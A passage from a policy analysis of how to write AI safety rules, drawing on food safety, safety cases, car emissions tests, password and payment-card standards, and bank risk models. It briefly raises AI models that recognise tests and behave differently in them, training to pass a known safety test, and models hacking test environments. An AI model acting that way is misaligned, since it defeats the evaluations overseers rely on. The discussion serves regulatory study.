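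The February policy also added sabotage by AI as a category, and it removed nuclear and radiological weapons and a reference to cyber operations. Anthropic covers cyberattacks and CBRN weapons in its separate compliance framework. Someone who compared only the voluntary policies would therefore wrongly conclude that Anthropic had dropped risks the Code requires it to assess.

### Other possible causes

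American state law is the strongest alternative explanation for the new compliance documents, because Anthropic and OpenAI also use theirs as the frameworks required by California's SB 53. OpenAI's section on manipulation is easier to attribute to the Code, because California did not require one.

Customer demand probably explains much of the security work. OpenAI's framework cites several ISO security standards and SOC 2, an audit report that businesses often request before they trust a supplier with their data. Companies were meeting such demands long before the AI Act. A hospital that buys an AI model wants to know that its patients' records are safe, with or without EU rules.

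Rising capabilities are a better explanation for cyber tests. When a model can find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, as Anthropic's Mythos could, its developer needs to know what customers could do with it. The same applies to models that work unsupervised for hours. A developer that tested these abilities more thoroughly in 2026 than in 2024 may have done so only because its models had become more capable.

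Incidents can change practice faster than any of these, but they also make regulators more demanding. After the summer's hacks, the European Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control. If OpenAI and Anthropic now isolate their test environments better, the hacks may have caused the improvement directly, or the AI Office's questions about the hacks may have helped. The companies' November replies should describe what they changed and could help separate these causes, but the Commission has not published the replies.

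## Should a rule specify the result, the method or the process?

The laws of California, New York and Illinois let developers choose their own tests. Lawmakers could instead have set a result that every model must achieve, or named the tests that every developer must run. Researchers who study regulation have worked out when each approach tends to succeed, mostly by looking at industries such as food and chemicals.

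### When each kind of rule works

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a company's work they target. A process rule targets planning, a method-prescriptive rule targets what the company does, and an outcome-based rule targets the results. If regulators could learn and check everything at no cost, all three would work equally well. In practice, the choice depends on whether a regulator can measure the result cheaply and whether it can find one method that suits every company, which is easier if the companies are alike and their technology is stable.

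| | Companies are alike and their technology is stable | Companies differ or their technology changes quickly |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can measure the result cheaply | Outcome-based or method-prescriptive rule | Outcome-based rule |
| The regulator cannot measure the result cheaply | Method-prescriptive rule | Process rule |

In the 1990s, American food regulators required each meat company to find the points in its production where it could control contamination. The company had to set a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, then monitor it and keep records. Regulators specified the process because they could not measure the result cheaply and plants varied too widely for them to prescribe one method. Inspectors could not see or smell bacteria in meat, and laboratory results sometimes arrived after the food had to ship.

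Salmonella in meat fell by roughly 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product, but without a comparison group it is unclear how much of the drop the rule caused. The evidence on toxic chemicals is somewhat stronger. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, found that manufacturing plants subject to planning rules reduced their toxic releases more than other plants.

Many of the food companies' plans were poor, however. In 2000 and 2001 the US Department of Agriculture examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the company had not analysed its hazards completely. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether a company followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. Coglianese and Lazer also point out that a company gains little by listing a hazard that an inspector would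 never notice and that would be expensive to fix. An AI developer that knows of an obscure weakness in its model has the same reason not to disclose it.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply the theory to AI and favour process rules. They argue that AI systems vary too much and change too quickly for fixed designs or uniform tests. They would still accept a standard performance test for AI with a narrow task, such as controlling a car's brakes, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for one test to cover.

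The argument about variety is weaker for frontier developers, because there are only a few of them and they build similar models in similar ways. The speed of change is a bigger obstacle to specifying a method. A rule that named the best available test might suit all of these companies when it took effect but be outdated two years later.

### One risk, three rules

A regulator that wants to stop released models from helping criminals break into hospital networks could write the rule in any of three ways.

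| | Outcome-based | Method-prescriptive | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | At most 1 in 10,000 requests for help with such an attack may get a usable answer | Run the university team's test 100 times before each release and install a specified filter | Assess how the model could help such attackers, test it, add suitable safeguards and review them regularly |
| What the developer must do | Reduce the rate by any means and prove the figure | Run the test, install the filter and keep records | Write attack scenarios, choose tests and safeguards, and justify the choices |
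| Research needed | A way to measure very low failure rates under attack | Evidence that this test and filter work better than the alternatives | Risk modelling, and studies that help officials recognise a weak test |
| How to comply without becoming safer | Test mostly crude requests that any model would refuse | Train the model to fail on this particular mock network | Write a plausible plan that omits the expensive hazards |

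The rule that prescribes a method is the easiest to enforce, because an official can count the 100 runs. Under the process rule, the official has to judge whether the developer's scenarios are realistic and whether its testers tried hard enough, which takes nearly as much expertise as doing the testing.

Regulators often try to clarify process rules with non-binding guidance. Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies may treat such guidance as binding anyway. The FDA's guide for fish processors, for example, let them use controls other than those it recommended, but a company that did so had to show scientifically that its own limits were adequate. Aircraft software companies faced a similar burden when they wanted to replace tests with mathematical proof. An example test from the AI Office could likewise discourage developers from using a different one.

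Slow reviews can have the same effect. Officials in two large meat inspection offices estimated that they would need up to five more years to review every plan. Coglianese and Lazer feared that companies would either have to keep their old plans until then or change them and operate for years without a review. A developer with a better test could face the same choice if the AI Office took that long to review plans.

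### How many trials would prove a low failure rate?

The outcome-based rule sounds precise, but a limit of 1 in 10,000 is expensive to verify. Suppose the model gives a usable answer with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is then:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To be 95 percent confident, testers find the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance. They can then rule out any higher failure rate. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

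*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the highest failure rate that testers can't rule out is:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if one fails.

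The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. A fleet of 2,000 would need under eight months, but putting that many cars on public roads would in effect mean releasing them before the test was finished.

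AI developers can run some tests much faster than carmakers can test cars on the road. A computer can send a model 30,000 written requests and score the answers automatically. Tests that involve a full attack on a mock network are more expensive. If each attempt costs $50 in computing, 30,000 attempts cost $1.5 million, and the developer might have to repeat them after a substantial update to the model.

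RAND's calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it will stay the same as in the test, as Strigini (2025) notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. For a car, that means similar roads and driving patterns. This is a reasonable assumption for ordinary traffic, because other drivers are not searching for situations in which the car will crash.

Criminals search for the model's weaknesses, and this breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose the testers try 300 ways of tricking the model and reword each one 100 times, for a total of 30,000 requests. If all the rewordings of a trick tend to succeed or fail together, the testers have run only about 300 independent trials. If none of the tricks works, they can rule out a failure rate above 1 percent, but they would need about 30,000 independent trials to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000.

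Even 30,000 truly different tricks would not solve the problem. An attacker who finds one that works can reuse and share it, so the failure rate among real attackers could jump from almost zero to almost 100 percent. A more useful measure might be how long a skilled team needs to find a trick that works reliably. But that time depends on the team's members and tools, so the rule would have to specify those too, and would then partly prescribe the method.

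A regulator could avoid having to measure anything in advance by imposing a general duty and punishing companies after harm occurs. Coglianese's example of such a duty is "Keep workplace free from recognized hazards". For AI, this would encourage developers to be careful only if investigators could trace an attack to a particular model and its developer could afford the damages. The punishment would also come after the hospital's patients had been harmed.

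### Safety cases

When nobody can measure the result directly, a regulator can require a company to make a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The regulator sets the goal and judges the argument, while the company chooses its methods. This makes safety cases the main way to apply an outcome-based rule to rare disasters.

The approach has roots in Britain's nuclear industry, where the government introduced licensing after a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957. It spread to offshore oil after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation, and regulations made this compulsory in 1992. Operators had mostly followed detailed requirements until then, but now they had to identify the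 major hazards and show that they had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable.

Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments that a safety case for frontier AI can use: the model lacks a dangerous ability, safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. For attacks on hospitals, the developer might begin with the first argument and cite the university team's test. The case would also have to show that the testers used good tools and made enough attempts. If the model took over the mock network, the argument would fail, and the developer would need evidence that its safeguards could stop real criminals.

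A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had become a box-ticking exercise. Because the Nimrod had flown for about thirty years, the people involved had assumed it was safe. BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified", but presented the task as complete.

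Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases", making them shorter and having the people who knew the equipment write them. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised a more basic objection in 2011. She argued that people who are asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and that there was little proof that safety cases worked better than other approaches. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who defend safety cases, have proposed that people writing a safety case look for reasons their argument might be wrong, record them and answer each one.

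That proposal addresses part of Leveson's objection, but a company could still list only the doubts it can easily answer. Someone outside the company therefore needs the skill to find the doubts it left out and the power to reject the case. A British offshore installation cannot operate until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The model report that the Code requires is similar to a safety case, but the AI Office doesn't have to accept it before the model is released, so a weak argument would not by itself delay the release.

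### How carmakers learned the emissions test

European car rules show what can happen when regulators measure a result with a fixed test. In 2009 the EU replaced voluntary commitments on carbon dioxide with mandatory targets for the average emissions of new cars. Carmakers could choose how to reach them, for example by improving engines or reducing weight. Official emissions had been falling by about 1 percent a year and later fell by about 4 percent a year, an improvement that ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2015) attributes directly to the targets. (The ICCT is the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation.)

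The official figures came from a laboratory, where each car followed a set pattern of speeds on rollers. Until 2017, carmakers used a test from the early 1990s that let them start with a fully charged battery and leave the air conditioning off. These choices improved the official figures without saving drivers any fuel. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2019) compared official figures with data from about 1.3 million cars on the road. In 2001, cars emitted about 8 percent more on the road than in the laboratory, and by 2017 they emitted 39 percent more.

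In 2017 the EU introduced a more realistic test, which reduced the gap between official and on-road emissions from 33 to 8 percent for 2018 cars. The gap then began to grow again. Official emissions fell by 7.3 percent between 2018 and 2022, while emissions on the road fell by only 2.3 percent (newmobility.news, *ICCT*, 2024). By 2022 the gap had reached 14.1 percent, according to *CO2 emissions from cars in the EU 14% higher than manufacturers claim* (Russel, 2024). The better test helped, but carmakers seem to have learned how to do well on it too.

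The targets still had some effect. To compare emissions across the whole period, ICCT (2024) converted the new test's results to the old scale. Official emissions fell by 19.5 percent between 2009 and 2022, while emissions on the road fell by 5.8 percent, less than a third as much.

Some companies went further than using a test's loopholes. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory test and reduce their pollution only during the test. American law expressly banned such "defeat devices", as The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) points out, but the company evaded US limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years. Regulators had already had a warning in 1998, when the US Environmental Protection Agency sued the leading makers of heavy-duty diesel engines, which agreed to pay $83 million, according to the Yale Journal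 on Regulation.

An AI developer could similarly train a model to do well on a known safety test without making it safer in use. This could happen by accident if the test's questions ended up in the training data. Unlike a car, a model might also learn to recognise tests and behave differently in them without anyone intending it.

The EU now also checks cars after sale. The European Commission says that new cars have had to carry fuel consumption meters since 2021 and that national authorities must test cars already in use. The first meter data covered a sample of cars registered in 2022. CarAdvice's *Real-world emissions 20 per cent higher than test results claim* reports that petrol cars used 23.7 percent more fuel than their official figures and diesel cars 18.1 percent more. Both figures are higher than the ICCT's estimate for the same year, which used reports from German drivers.

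The closest equivalent for AI is to monitor how people use a released model and count how often its safeguards fail. The developer can add any successful attack that its tests missed to the next round of tests. But the count includes only detected failures, and the developer cannot monitor copies of a model that people have downloaded. A developer that calculates its own failure rate also has a reason to choose a method that makes the rate look low, as banks did when regulators let them use their own models to calculate their risk.

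### Which rules bring in new methods

Outcome-based rules give developers the strongest reason to adopt new methods, because developers benefit from a cheaper or better technique as soon as it works. This holds only if the measure of the result is hard to manipulate. Otherwise, developers may put their research into passing the test.

Rules that prescribe a method are better at spreading methods that already exist, as DO-178B did with its coverage criterion for aircraft software. Even a developer with no safety researchers could follow an instruction to run the university team's test. But a developer with a better test would have to run both tests or persuade the regulator to change the rule.

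The effect of a process rule depends heavily on who checks the company's work. Developers can keep using their existing tests if officials accept any well-presented plan, but new methods could spread within months if officials follow the research and ask why a developer ignored a better test. The Code's "state of the art" requirement gives officials a reason to ask that question, but they have to know the research well enough to recognise a poor answer.

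Most AI instruments mix these types of rule because a single risk has parts that need different treatment. Protecting a model's parameters from theft is largely a familiar security problem, so the Code can list specific measures such as multi-factor authentication. Elicitation techniques change much faster, so the Code sets standards for how well companies must carry out elicitation. Coglianese and Crum also think a specific rule can be part of a broader process. For example, a law could require a chatbot to give information about a crisis line when someone asks how to harm themselves, while the developer remains responsible for finding other dangers.

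Regulators in older industries also combine different types of rule. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* reviewed safety rules for pipelines and offshore oil and gas, and found that regulators often required company-wide safety management and also set specific requirements for known hazards. It found little systematic evidence about which type of rule works best in which conditions, so the case for combining them rests more on theory and experience than on direct comparisons.

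Mixing rules about results, methods and processes has a disadvantage too, because companies may prioritize the requirements that officials can check most easily. A developer short of time before a launch might encrypt its model's parameters properly but rush the elicitation.

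## What happened when security and banking rules fixed their methods early?

Banks and companies that hold sensitive data have followed rules about technical methods for decades. In several cases, researchers found serious flaws in a method after regulators or auditors had adopted it, and companies kept using it for years.

### Passwords

American government guidance has recommended regular password changes since the 1980s. Computers were slow then, and an attacker could need months to guess a password, so changing it in the meantime made sense. In 2004 NIST published a guideline that gave such rules a numerical basis. Its lead author, Bill Burr, estimated how hard passwords were to guess and gave extra credit to systems that required capital letters and symbols. The guideline also limited an attacker's chance of guessing a password over its whole lifetime, which made short lifetimes look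 safer. Burr had little data on real passwords, and he told the Wall Street Journal in 2017 that he regretted much of the advice.

*The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) was the first large study of forced password changes. It covered a university that made people choose a new password every three months. Each password needed at least eight characters, including a letter, a digit and a symbol. The researchers obtained 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts and cracked as many as they could. For 7,752 accounts, they could then test whether an old password gave away a later one. Their program tried small alterations to the old password, such as changing "tar!heel1" to "tar!heel2".

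An attacker who could test guesses on their own computer would have found the new password for 41 percent of these accounts, in under three seconds each on average. An attacker limited to guessing on the login page would have broken into 13 percent within five guesses and 18 percent within ten. People who had altered an old password before tended to do it again, and the program found the new password for 63 percent of them.

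The study left out accounts for which the researchers had no usable old password, and the owners of those accounts may have chosen their passwords more carefully. But even if the faster attack had failed on all of those accounts, it would have worked on about 31 percent of the full 10,374. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether forced changes also led people to pick weaker passwords in the first place. Habib, Emami Naeini and colleagues later asked workers about this in two surveys, reported in *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies*. They found little sign that people picked weaker passwords for this reason, but the replacement passwords did not seem any stronger than the old ones.

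NIST reversed its advice on passwords in June 2017. It told online services not to require particular mixtures of characters and not to make users change a password without evidence that someone had stolen it. Services should instead reject passwords that appear on lists of common or stolen ones. In 2025 NIST strengthened "should not" to "shall not".

Audit rules took longer to change. NIST's own catalogue of security controls for federal systems included a maximum password lifetime until September 2020. The payment card industry's standard required a new password every 90 days. A version published in March 2022 added alternatives, but companies could keep using the old version until March 2024, fourteen years after the study. Even now, a company that protects an account with only a password must change that password every 90 days unless it continually analyses the account's security.

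Microsoft's experience helps to explain the delay. In 2019 the company removed password expiry from its recommended Windows settings, which many auditors use as a checklist. It preferred measures such as lists of banned passwords, but said it could not add them to the recommended settings because Windows had no built-in option for them. These better protections also took auditors more work to verify than an expiry period, which they could check at a glance.

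### Payment cards and federal systems

The 90-day rule was a small part of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which Visa, Mastercard and other card companies introduced in 2004. Shops and payment processors that want to accept cards agree to the standard by contract, though it isn't a law. Its twelve main requirements include firewalls, encryption, access limits and regular testing. Large merchants have a yearly assessment, usually by an approved outside firm, and approved suppliers scan their systems every quarter.

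Target, an American retailer, passed its assessment in September 2013. About two months later, attackers used a refrigeration contractor's stolen login to enter its network and took the details of 40 million cards. Target's security software raised alarms, but staff did not act on them in time. Heartland, a payment processor, also passed an assessment in 2008, and attackers stole data on about 130 million cards from it that same year.

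Defenders of the standard reply that such companies had stopped complying by the time of the attack. Verizon, which investigates card breaches, reported in 2015 that none of the breached companies it had examined over ten years was fully compliant at the time of the breach. It also found that fewer than a third of companies were still fully compliant a year after passing the assessment, which suggests that many prepare for it and then relax. However, investigators who look for a lapse after a breach will usually find one, so Verizon's first finding is weak evidence that full compliance would have prevented the attacks.

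US federal agencies follow a law called FISMA, which Congress passed in 2002 and updated in 2014. Each agency lists its computer systems, rates how much harm a breach of each would cause, chooses controls from NIST's catalogue and tests them. A senior official then authorises the system, and the agency's inspector general reviews the programme every year.

In its early years, this process produced a lot of paperwork. The State Department's head of information security told Congress in 2010 that the department had spent $133 million over six years on 95,000 pages of documents about some 150 systems. Many of the descriptions were out of date almost as soon as staff finished them. The department began scanning its computers every few days and grading each office on the results, and its measured risk fell by about 90 percent in a year. But the department had designed the measure itself, and government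 auditors later noted that it covered only Windows computers.

FISMA reviews can also give useful warnings. In November 2014 the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps federal employees' records, reported that eleven major systems had no valid authorisation and suggested that the agency consider shutting them down. The agency kept them running, and the next year it disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people.

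The best evidence on whether compliance reduces breaches comes from American hospitals, which must report large breaches whether or not they have passed an assessment. In *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018), Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson compared hospitals that had formally attested to meeting federal standards for electronic records, which included a security review, with similar hospitals that had not. The attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but the improvement did not continue in the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and later fell. In a 2014 study, Kwon and Johnson found that hospitals that invested in security before a breach had fewer failures later, but the benefit was smaller when an outside requirement had prompted the investment.

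A simpler British scheme, Cyber Essentials, certifies five basic protections, including firewalls and prompt software updates. The British government reports that organisations with these protections make 92 percent fewer insurance claims. Careful organisations are more likely to join, so the scheme probably accounts for only part of that difference. Still, the evidence favours requiring a few basic protections that go out of date slowly, though it doesn't show that a certified company can resist a skilled attacker.

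### How banks measured trading losses

In the early 1990s, large banks began to summarise the risk of their trading in a single number, *value at risk* (VaR). Suppose a bank calculates how much its current investments would gain or lose if each of the last 500 days' market movements happened again. The five largest losses are $30 million, $18 million, $14 million, $12 million and $11 million, and the sixth is $10 million. The loss exceeds $10 million in 5 of the 500 cases, or 1 percent, so the bank's one-day VaR at the 99 percent level is $10 million.

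From 1996, the Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on international banking standards, let banks use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. A bank with a lower VaR needed less capital, so supervisors had to check that the models did not understate risk. The Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) adopted a check that many banks already used. The bank counts the *exceptions*, the days on which it lost more than its VaR, over about 250 trading days.

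An accurate model should have 2.5 exceptions a year on average. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly *k* exceptions is:

C(250, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. Zero to four exceptions put the bank in the green zone, where supervisors normally do nothing. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where supervisors ask questions and generally require more capital. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where supervisors presume the model is wrong. The table gives the formula's results for an accurate model and two that understate risk.

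| Share of days on which losses stay within the VaR | Chance of green | Chance of yellow | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 97% | 13% | 65% | 22% |

A model that produces twice as many exceptions as it should therefore has a 44 percent chance of looking fine. The Basel Committee knew about this weakness but accepted the test because it thought a clear, if imperfect, standard was better than judgment alone. It promised to incorporate better methods as they appeared.

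A more basic flaw of VaR is that it ignores how bad the worst days are. If the largest loss in the example were $300 million instead of $30 million, the VaR would still be $10 million. *Coherent Measures of Risk*, an influential 1999 critique by the mathematician Philippe Artzner and three colleagues, also showed that VaR can make a diversified set of investments look riskier than its parts. *Expected shortfall* avoids both problems by averaging the losses beyond a cutoff. In the example, the five worst losses average $17 million, and they would average $71 million if the largest were $300 million.

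After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee added a second VaR figure based on a period of market stress. In May 2012 it proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall, according to Central Banking's *Basel Committee proposes scrapping VAR*, and it issued the final standard in 2016.

In *Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant*, Paul Embrechts of ETH Zürich objected that nobody could properly check expected shortfall against results. Counting exceptions to VaR is simple, but a single day's loss cannot show whether an estimated average of rare losses was right. Other researchers have since proposed ways to test expected shortfall, but the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the current version of the rules, still bases its backtest on the older measure, VaR, with 250 days of results and the zone boundaries of 1996. It also adds tests for each trading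 desk, including one that compares the risk model's profits and losses with those from the bank's own pricing systems.

Regulators agreed on a better method long ago, but many banks are still waiting for the new capital rules because no regulator wants to make its own banks bear the cost first. Britain's regulator proposed delaying the rules for banks' own models until January 2028 because it was unclear when other countries would act (Finadium's *UK regulator consults on Basel 3.1 with FRTB delayed to 2028*). The European Commission also postponed its version several times. Under its June 2026 plan, a revised regime would run from 2027 to the end of 2029 unless governments or the European Parliament vetoed it (Invezz's *EU extends timeline for trading risk capital framework by three years*, 2026). An earlier report, Mondo Visione's *EU To Delay FRTB Regulation Amid 'Concerns' Over EU Bank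 Competitiveness* (2026), described a temporary multiplier that would cancel the increase in banks' capital requirements.

### JPMorgan replaces its model

A bank can also change its method too easily. In late 2011 JPMorgan Chase told its Chief Investment Office to reduce the assets that counted towards its capital requirements. The office instead bought more credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will repay their debts. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reports that the face value of these positions, after subtracting offsetting bets, grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months.

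In January 2012 the trades pushed VaR over the limit for both the office and the whole bank. Analysts argued that the existing model overstated the risk, and at the end of the month the office hurriedly adopted a new one without the approval it needed from its regulator. The new model halved the office's reported VaR, which ended the breach and allowed the traders to take more risk.

The new model required staff to enter data by hand, and its formulas contained errors. The bank withdrew it on 10 May and went back to the old one. By the end of the year, the trades had lost at least $6.2 billion. In February, another of the bank's measures had shown a possible yearly loss of $6.3 billion, but staff in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". The old VaR model may have been too cautious in some respects, but the bank replaced it just when its result was inconvenient, without properly checking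 the new one.

### Approved credit models that understated risk

Since 2007, rules known as Basel II have also let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against loans. The requirement for a loan to a company without a credit rating, which was fixed under the older approach, now rises with the bank's estimate of the probability that the borrower will default within a year. Supervisors had to approve each model, and a bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years.

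In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) tested these models with German loan records from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks used the new approach, but they included the largest banks and made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models in stages, so for several years a bank's own estimates determined its capital for some of its loans but not for others.

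Suppose a company borrows from two large banks. Both estimate the company's probability of default, but only the first bank can reduce its own capital requirement by giving a low figure. Because both are estimating the same probability for the same year, their figures should be similar. Behn and colleagues compared such estimates and found that they were 22 to 29 percent lower when they affected the bank's capital requirement. For a typical borrower, this reduced the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

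In every year of the study, more borrowers defaulted than the approved models predicted, so the lower estimates were not more accurate. If the banks had used actual default rates, their required capital for these loans would have been €34.7 billion, or 76 percent, higher. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans on average, which suggests they knew the loans were risky. The understatement was greatest where banks had most to gain, for example at those with little capital to spare.

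Outright fraud is an unlikely explanation, because banks didn't lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a group of loans moved to the new approach. The underestimation was worse for loans made after the reform, so the incentive probably affected how banks assessed new borrowers. The approved models were better than the others at ranking borrowers from safe to risky, so a supervisor who checked only the ranking could have approved a model whose estimates were all too low.

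The Basel Committee responded in 2017 by limiting how far banks can lower their capital requirements by using their own models. Once the limit applies in full, a bank's total risk-weighted assets, which determine its capital requirement, cannot fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard method would give. According to JD Supra's *Prudential regulation in 2026*, the transition in Britain and the EU should end in 2030, eighteen years after the last loans in the study.

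### "Effective challenge" and the paperwork around it

American regulators tried to improve banks' models without prescribing a method. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with no stake in the model. Reviewers need a reason to be critical, enough expertise to find flaws and enough influence to get them fixed. At JPMorgan, a reviewer would have needed all of these to stop the new VaR model. Slides from the St. Louis Fed warn that independence on an organisation chart is not enough.

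The guidance also called for documentation, a list of all models and a review of each at least once a year. Examiners can check these far more easily than the quality of a challenge. In *Regulatory blitz weakening model risk management, say banks*, a banker complained of "a tremendous focus on form and not much focus on substance". In *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, banks objected that their few specialists spent too much time on unimportant models. Banks would benefit from lighter rules, so their complaints are not strong evidence. A 2025 clarification from another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), is more convincing. It told small banks that the OCC's guidance had never required them to validate their models every year. The OCC would hardly have needed to say this unless banks or examiners had been treating annual validation as a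 requirement.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, in a joint decision with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new guidance keeps effective challenge but drops the yearly review and lets each bank decide how often to check a model. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The decision also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

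The change should reduce paperwork, but it could also make it easier to ignore a reviewer. For example, a bank can use a model before validating it if it has "an urgent business need", which JPMorgan's traders would probably have claimed. The bank then has to pay more attention to the model's limits and consider extra controls.

The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces that regulators will ask for information about how banks use them. Regulators have therefore avoided prescribing a fixed method for these systems, but banks have to work out their own for now.

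### Why methods freeze, and whether AI is different

Auditors need something they can check quickly and defend if the client objects, such as a password's age or the date of a model's last review. This pressure to freeze methods is still weak in frontier AI because few formal audits have taken place, but it will grow as the White House accord's auditors start work and Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028.

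Companies also fear dropping a listed method. If a shop stops forcing password changes and is then breached, it has to explain its decision to the card companies, while a shop that followed the rule can point to its certificate. Drug companies likewise kept running an old heart-rhythm study that they knew the FDA would accept. This fear should be weaker among frontier developers, which employ many researchers and invented some of the tests. The Code also gives them less protection for using an old test, because it requires methods beyond accepted best practice. A smaller developer with no evaluation team would have more reason to copy whatever test an official document mentioned.

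Suppliers can also keep an old method in use. PCI DSS created steady work for approved assessors and scanning companies, and bank regulators' guidance did the same for consultants who validate models. A supplier that has trained its staff and built software around a requirement loses money when the requirement disappears. Frontier AI has few such businesses so far. Many of its tests come from government institutes, universities and nonprofits, which often give them away. Compulsory audits could change this by creating customers who need the same certificate every year.

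Slow revision is probably more dangerous in AI than it was in banking or security, because developers release new frontier models every few months. The card industry took five years to add alternatives to its password rule after NIST changed its advice, and replacing VaR has taken more than fourteen years from the first proposal. International competition could make delays worse, as it has with the Basel rules. Britain's government has rejected compulsory AI testing partly because it doesn't want to legislate alone.

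AI regulators also have less evidence that could expose a bad method. A bank can compare its VaR with a new result every trading day, and Behn and colleagues could count actual defaults. Severe harms from AI are too rare for checks like these. A test that has become too easy is simple to recognise, because every new model scores close to 100 percent. But if a test underestimates models' capabilities, its results may seem reassuring for years.

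Developers, who run most of their own tests, have the same conflict of interest as the German banks. Suppose a developer replaces the university team's test with a new one shortly after its model crosses a danger threshold on the old one. The new test may well be better, but the developer should run both on the same model and explain why the results differ before it relies on the lower one.

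## Are AI evaluation methods ready to be written into rules?

Researchers still disagree about what scores on many AI tests mean. Value at risk had serious flaws when bank regulators adopted it, but people at least agreed on what the number meant.

### Do tests measure what they claim?

A test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is named after. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53 percent gave any evidence of construct validity, and only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Most articles defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as is common for concepts such as "harmlessness".

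Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many borrowed questions from human exams, which can give misleading results. For example, a mathematics contest that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model could do well on it and still fail at the same calculation with larger numbers.

The review covered academic benchmarks published up to 2024, and few of them resemble the tests for dangerous capabilities that developers run before a release. Some of those tests may be better made, but developers also use public benchmarks, including to assess safety.

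Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether tests with the same label ranked the models in a similar order. Tests of reasoning and knowledge mostly did, but tests of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often did not. Some pairs of these safety tests gave nearly unrelated or opposite rankings. The gap in agreement between capability tests and safety tests was wider among models released since October 2024. Two tests scored by a language model also tended to agree more than two tests of the same concept.

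BBQ, a widely used bias test, may mostly measure reasoning ability. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings on BBQ's accuracy score matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests.

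Tests of bias may disagree because "bias" can cover several different things, so disagreement doesn't prove that any of the tests is bad. It is still a problem for a regulator, because if a law required "a recognised test of bias", a developer could pick the one that made its model look best. A rule based only on refusals would have another flaw, since models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

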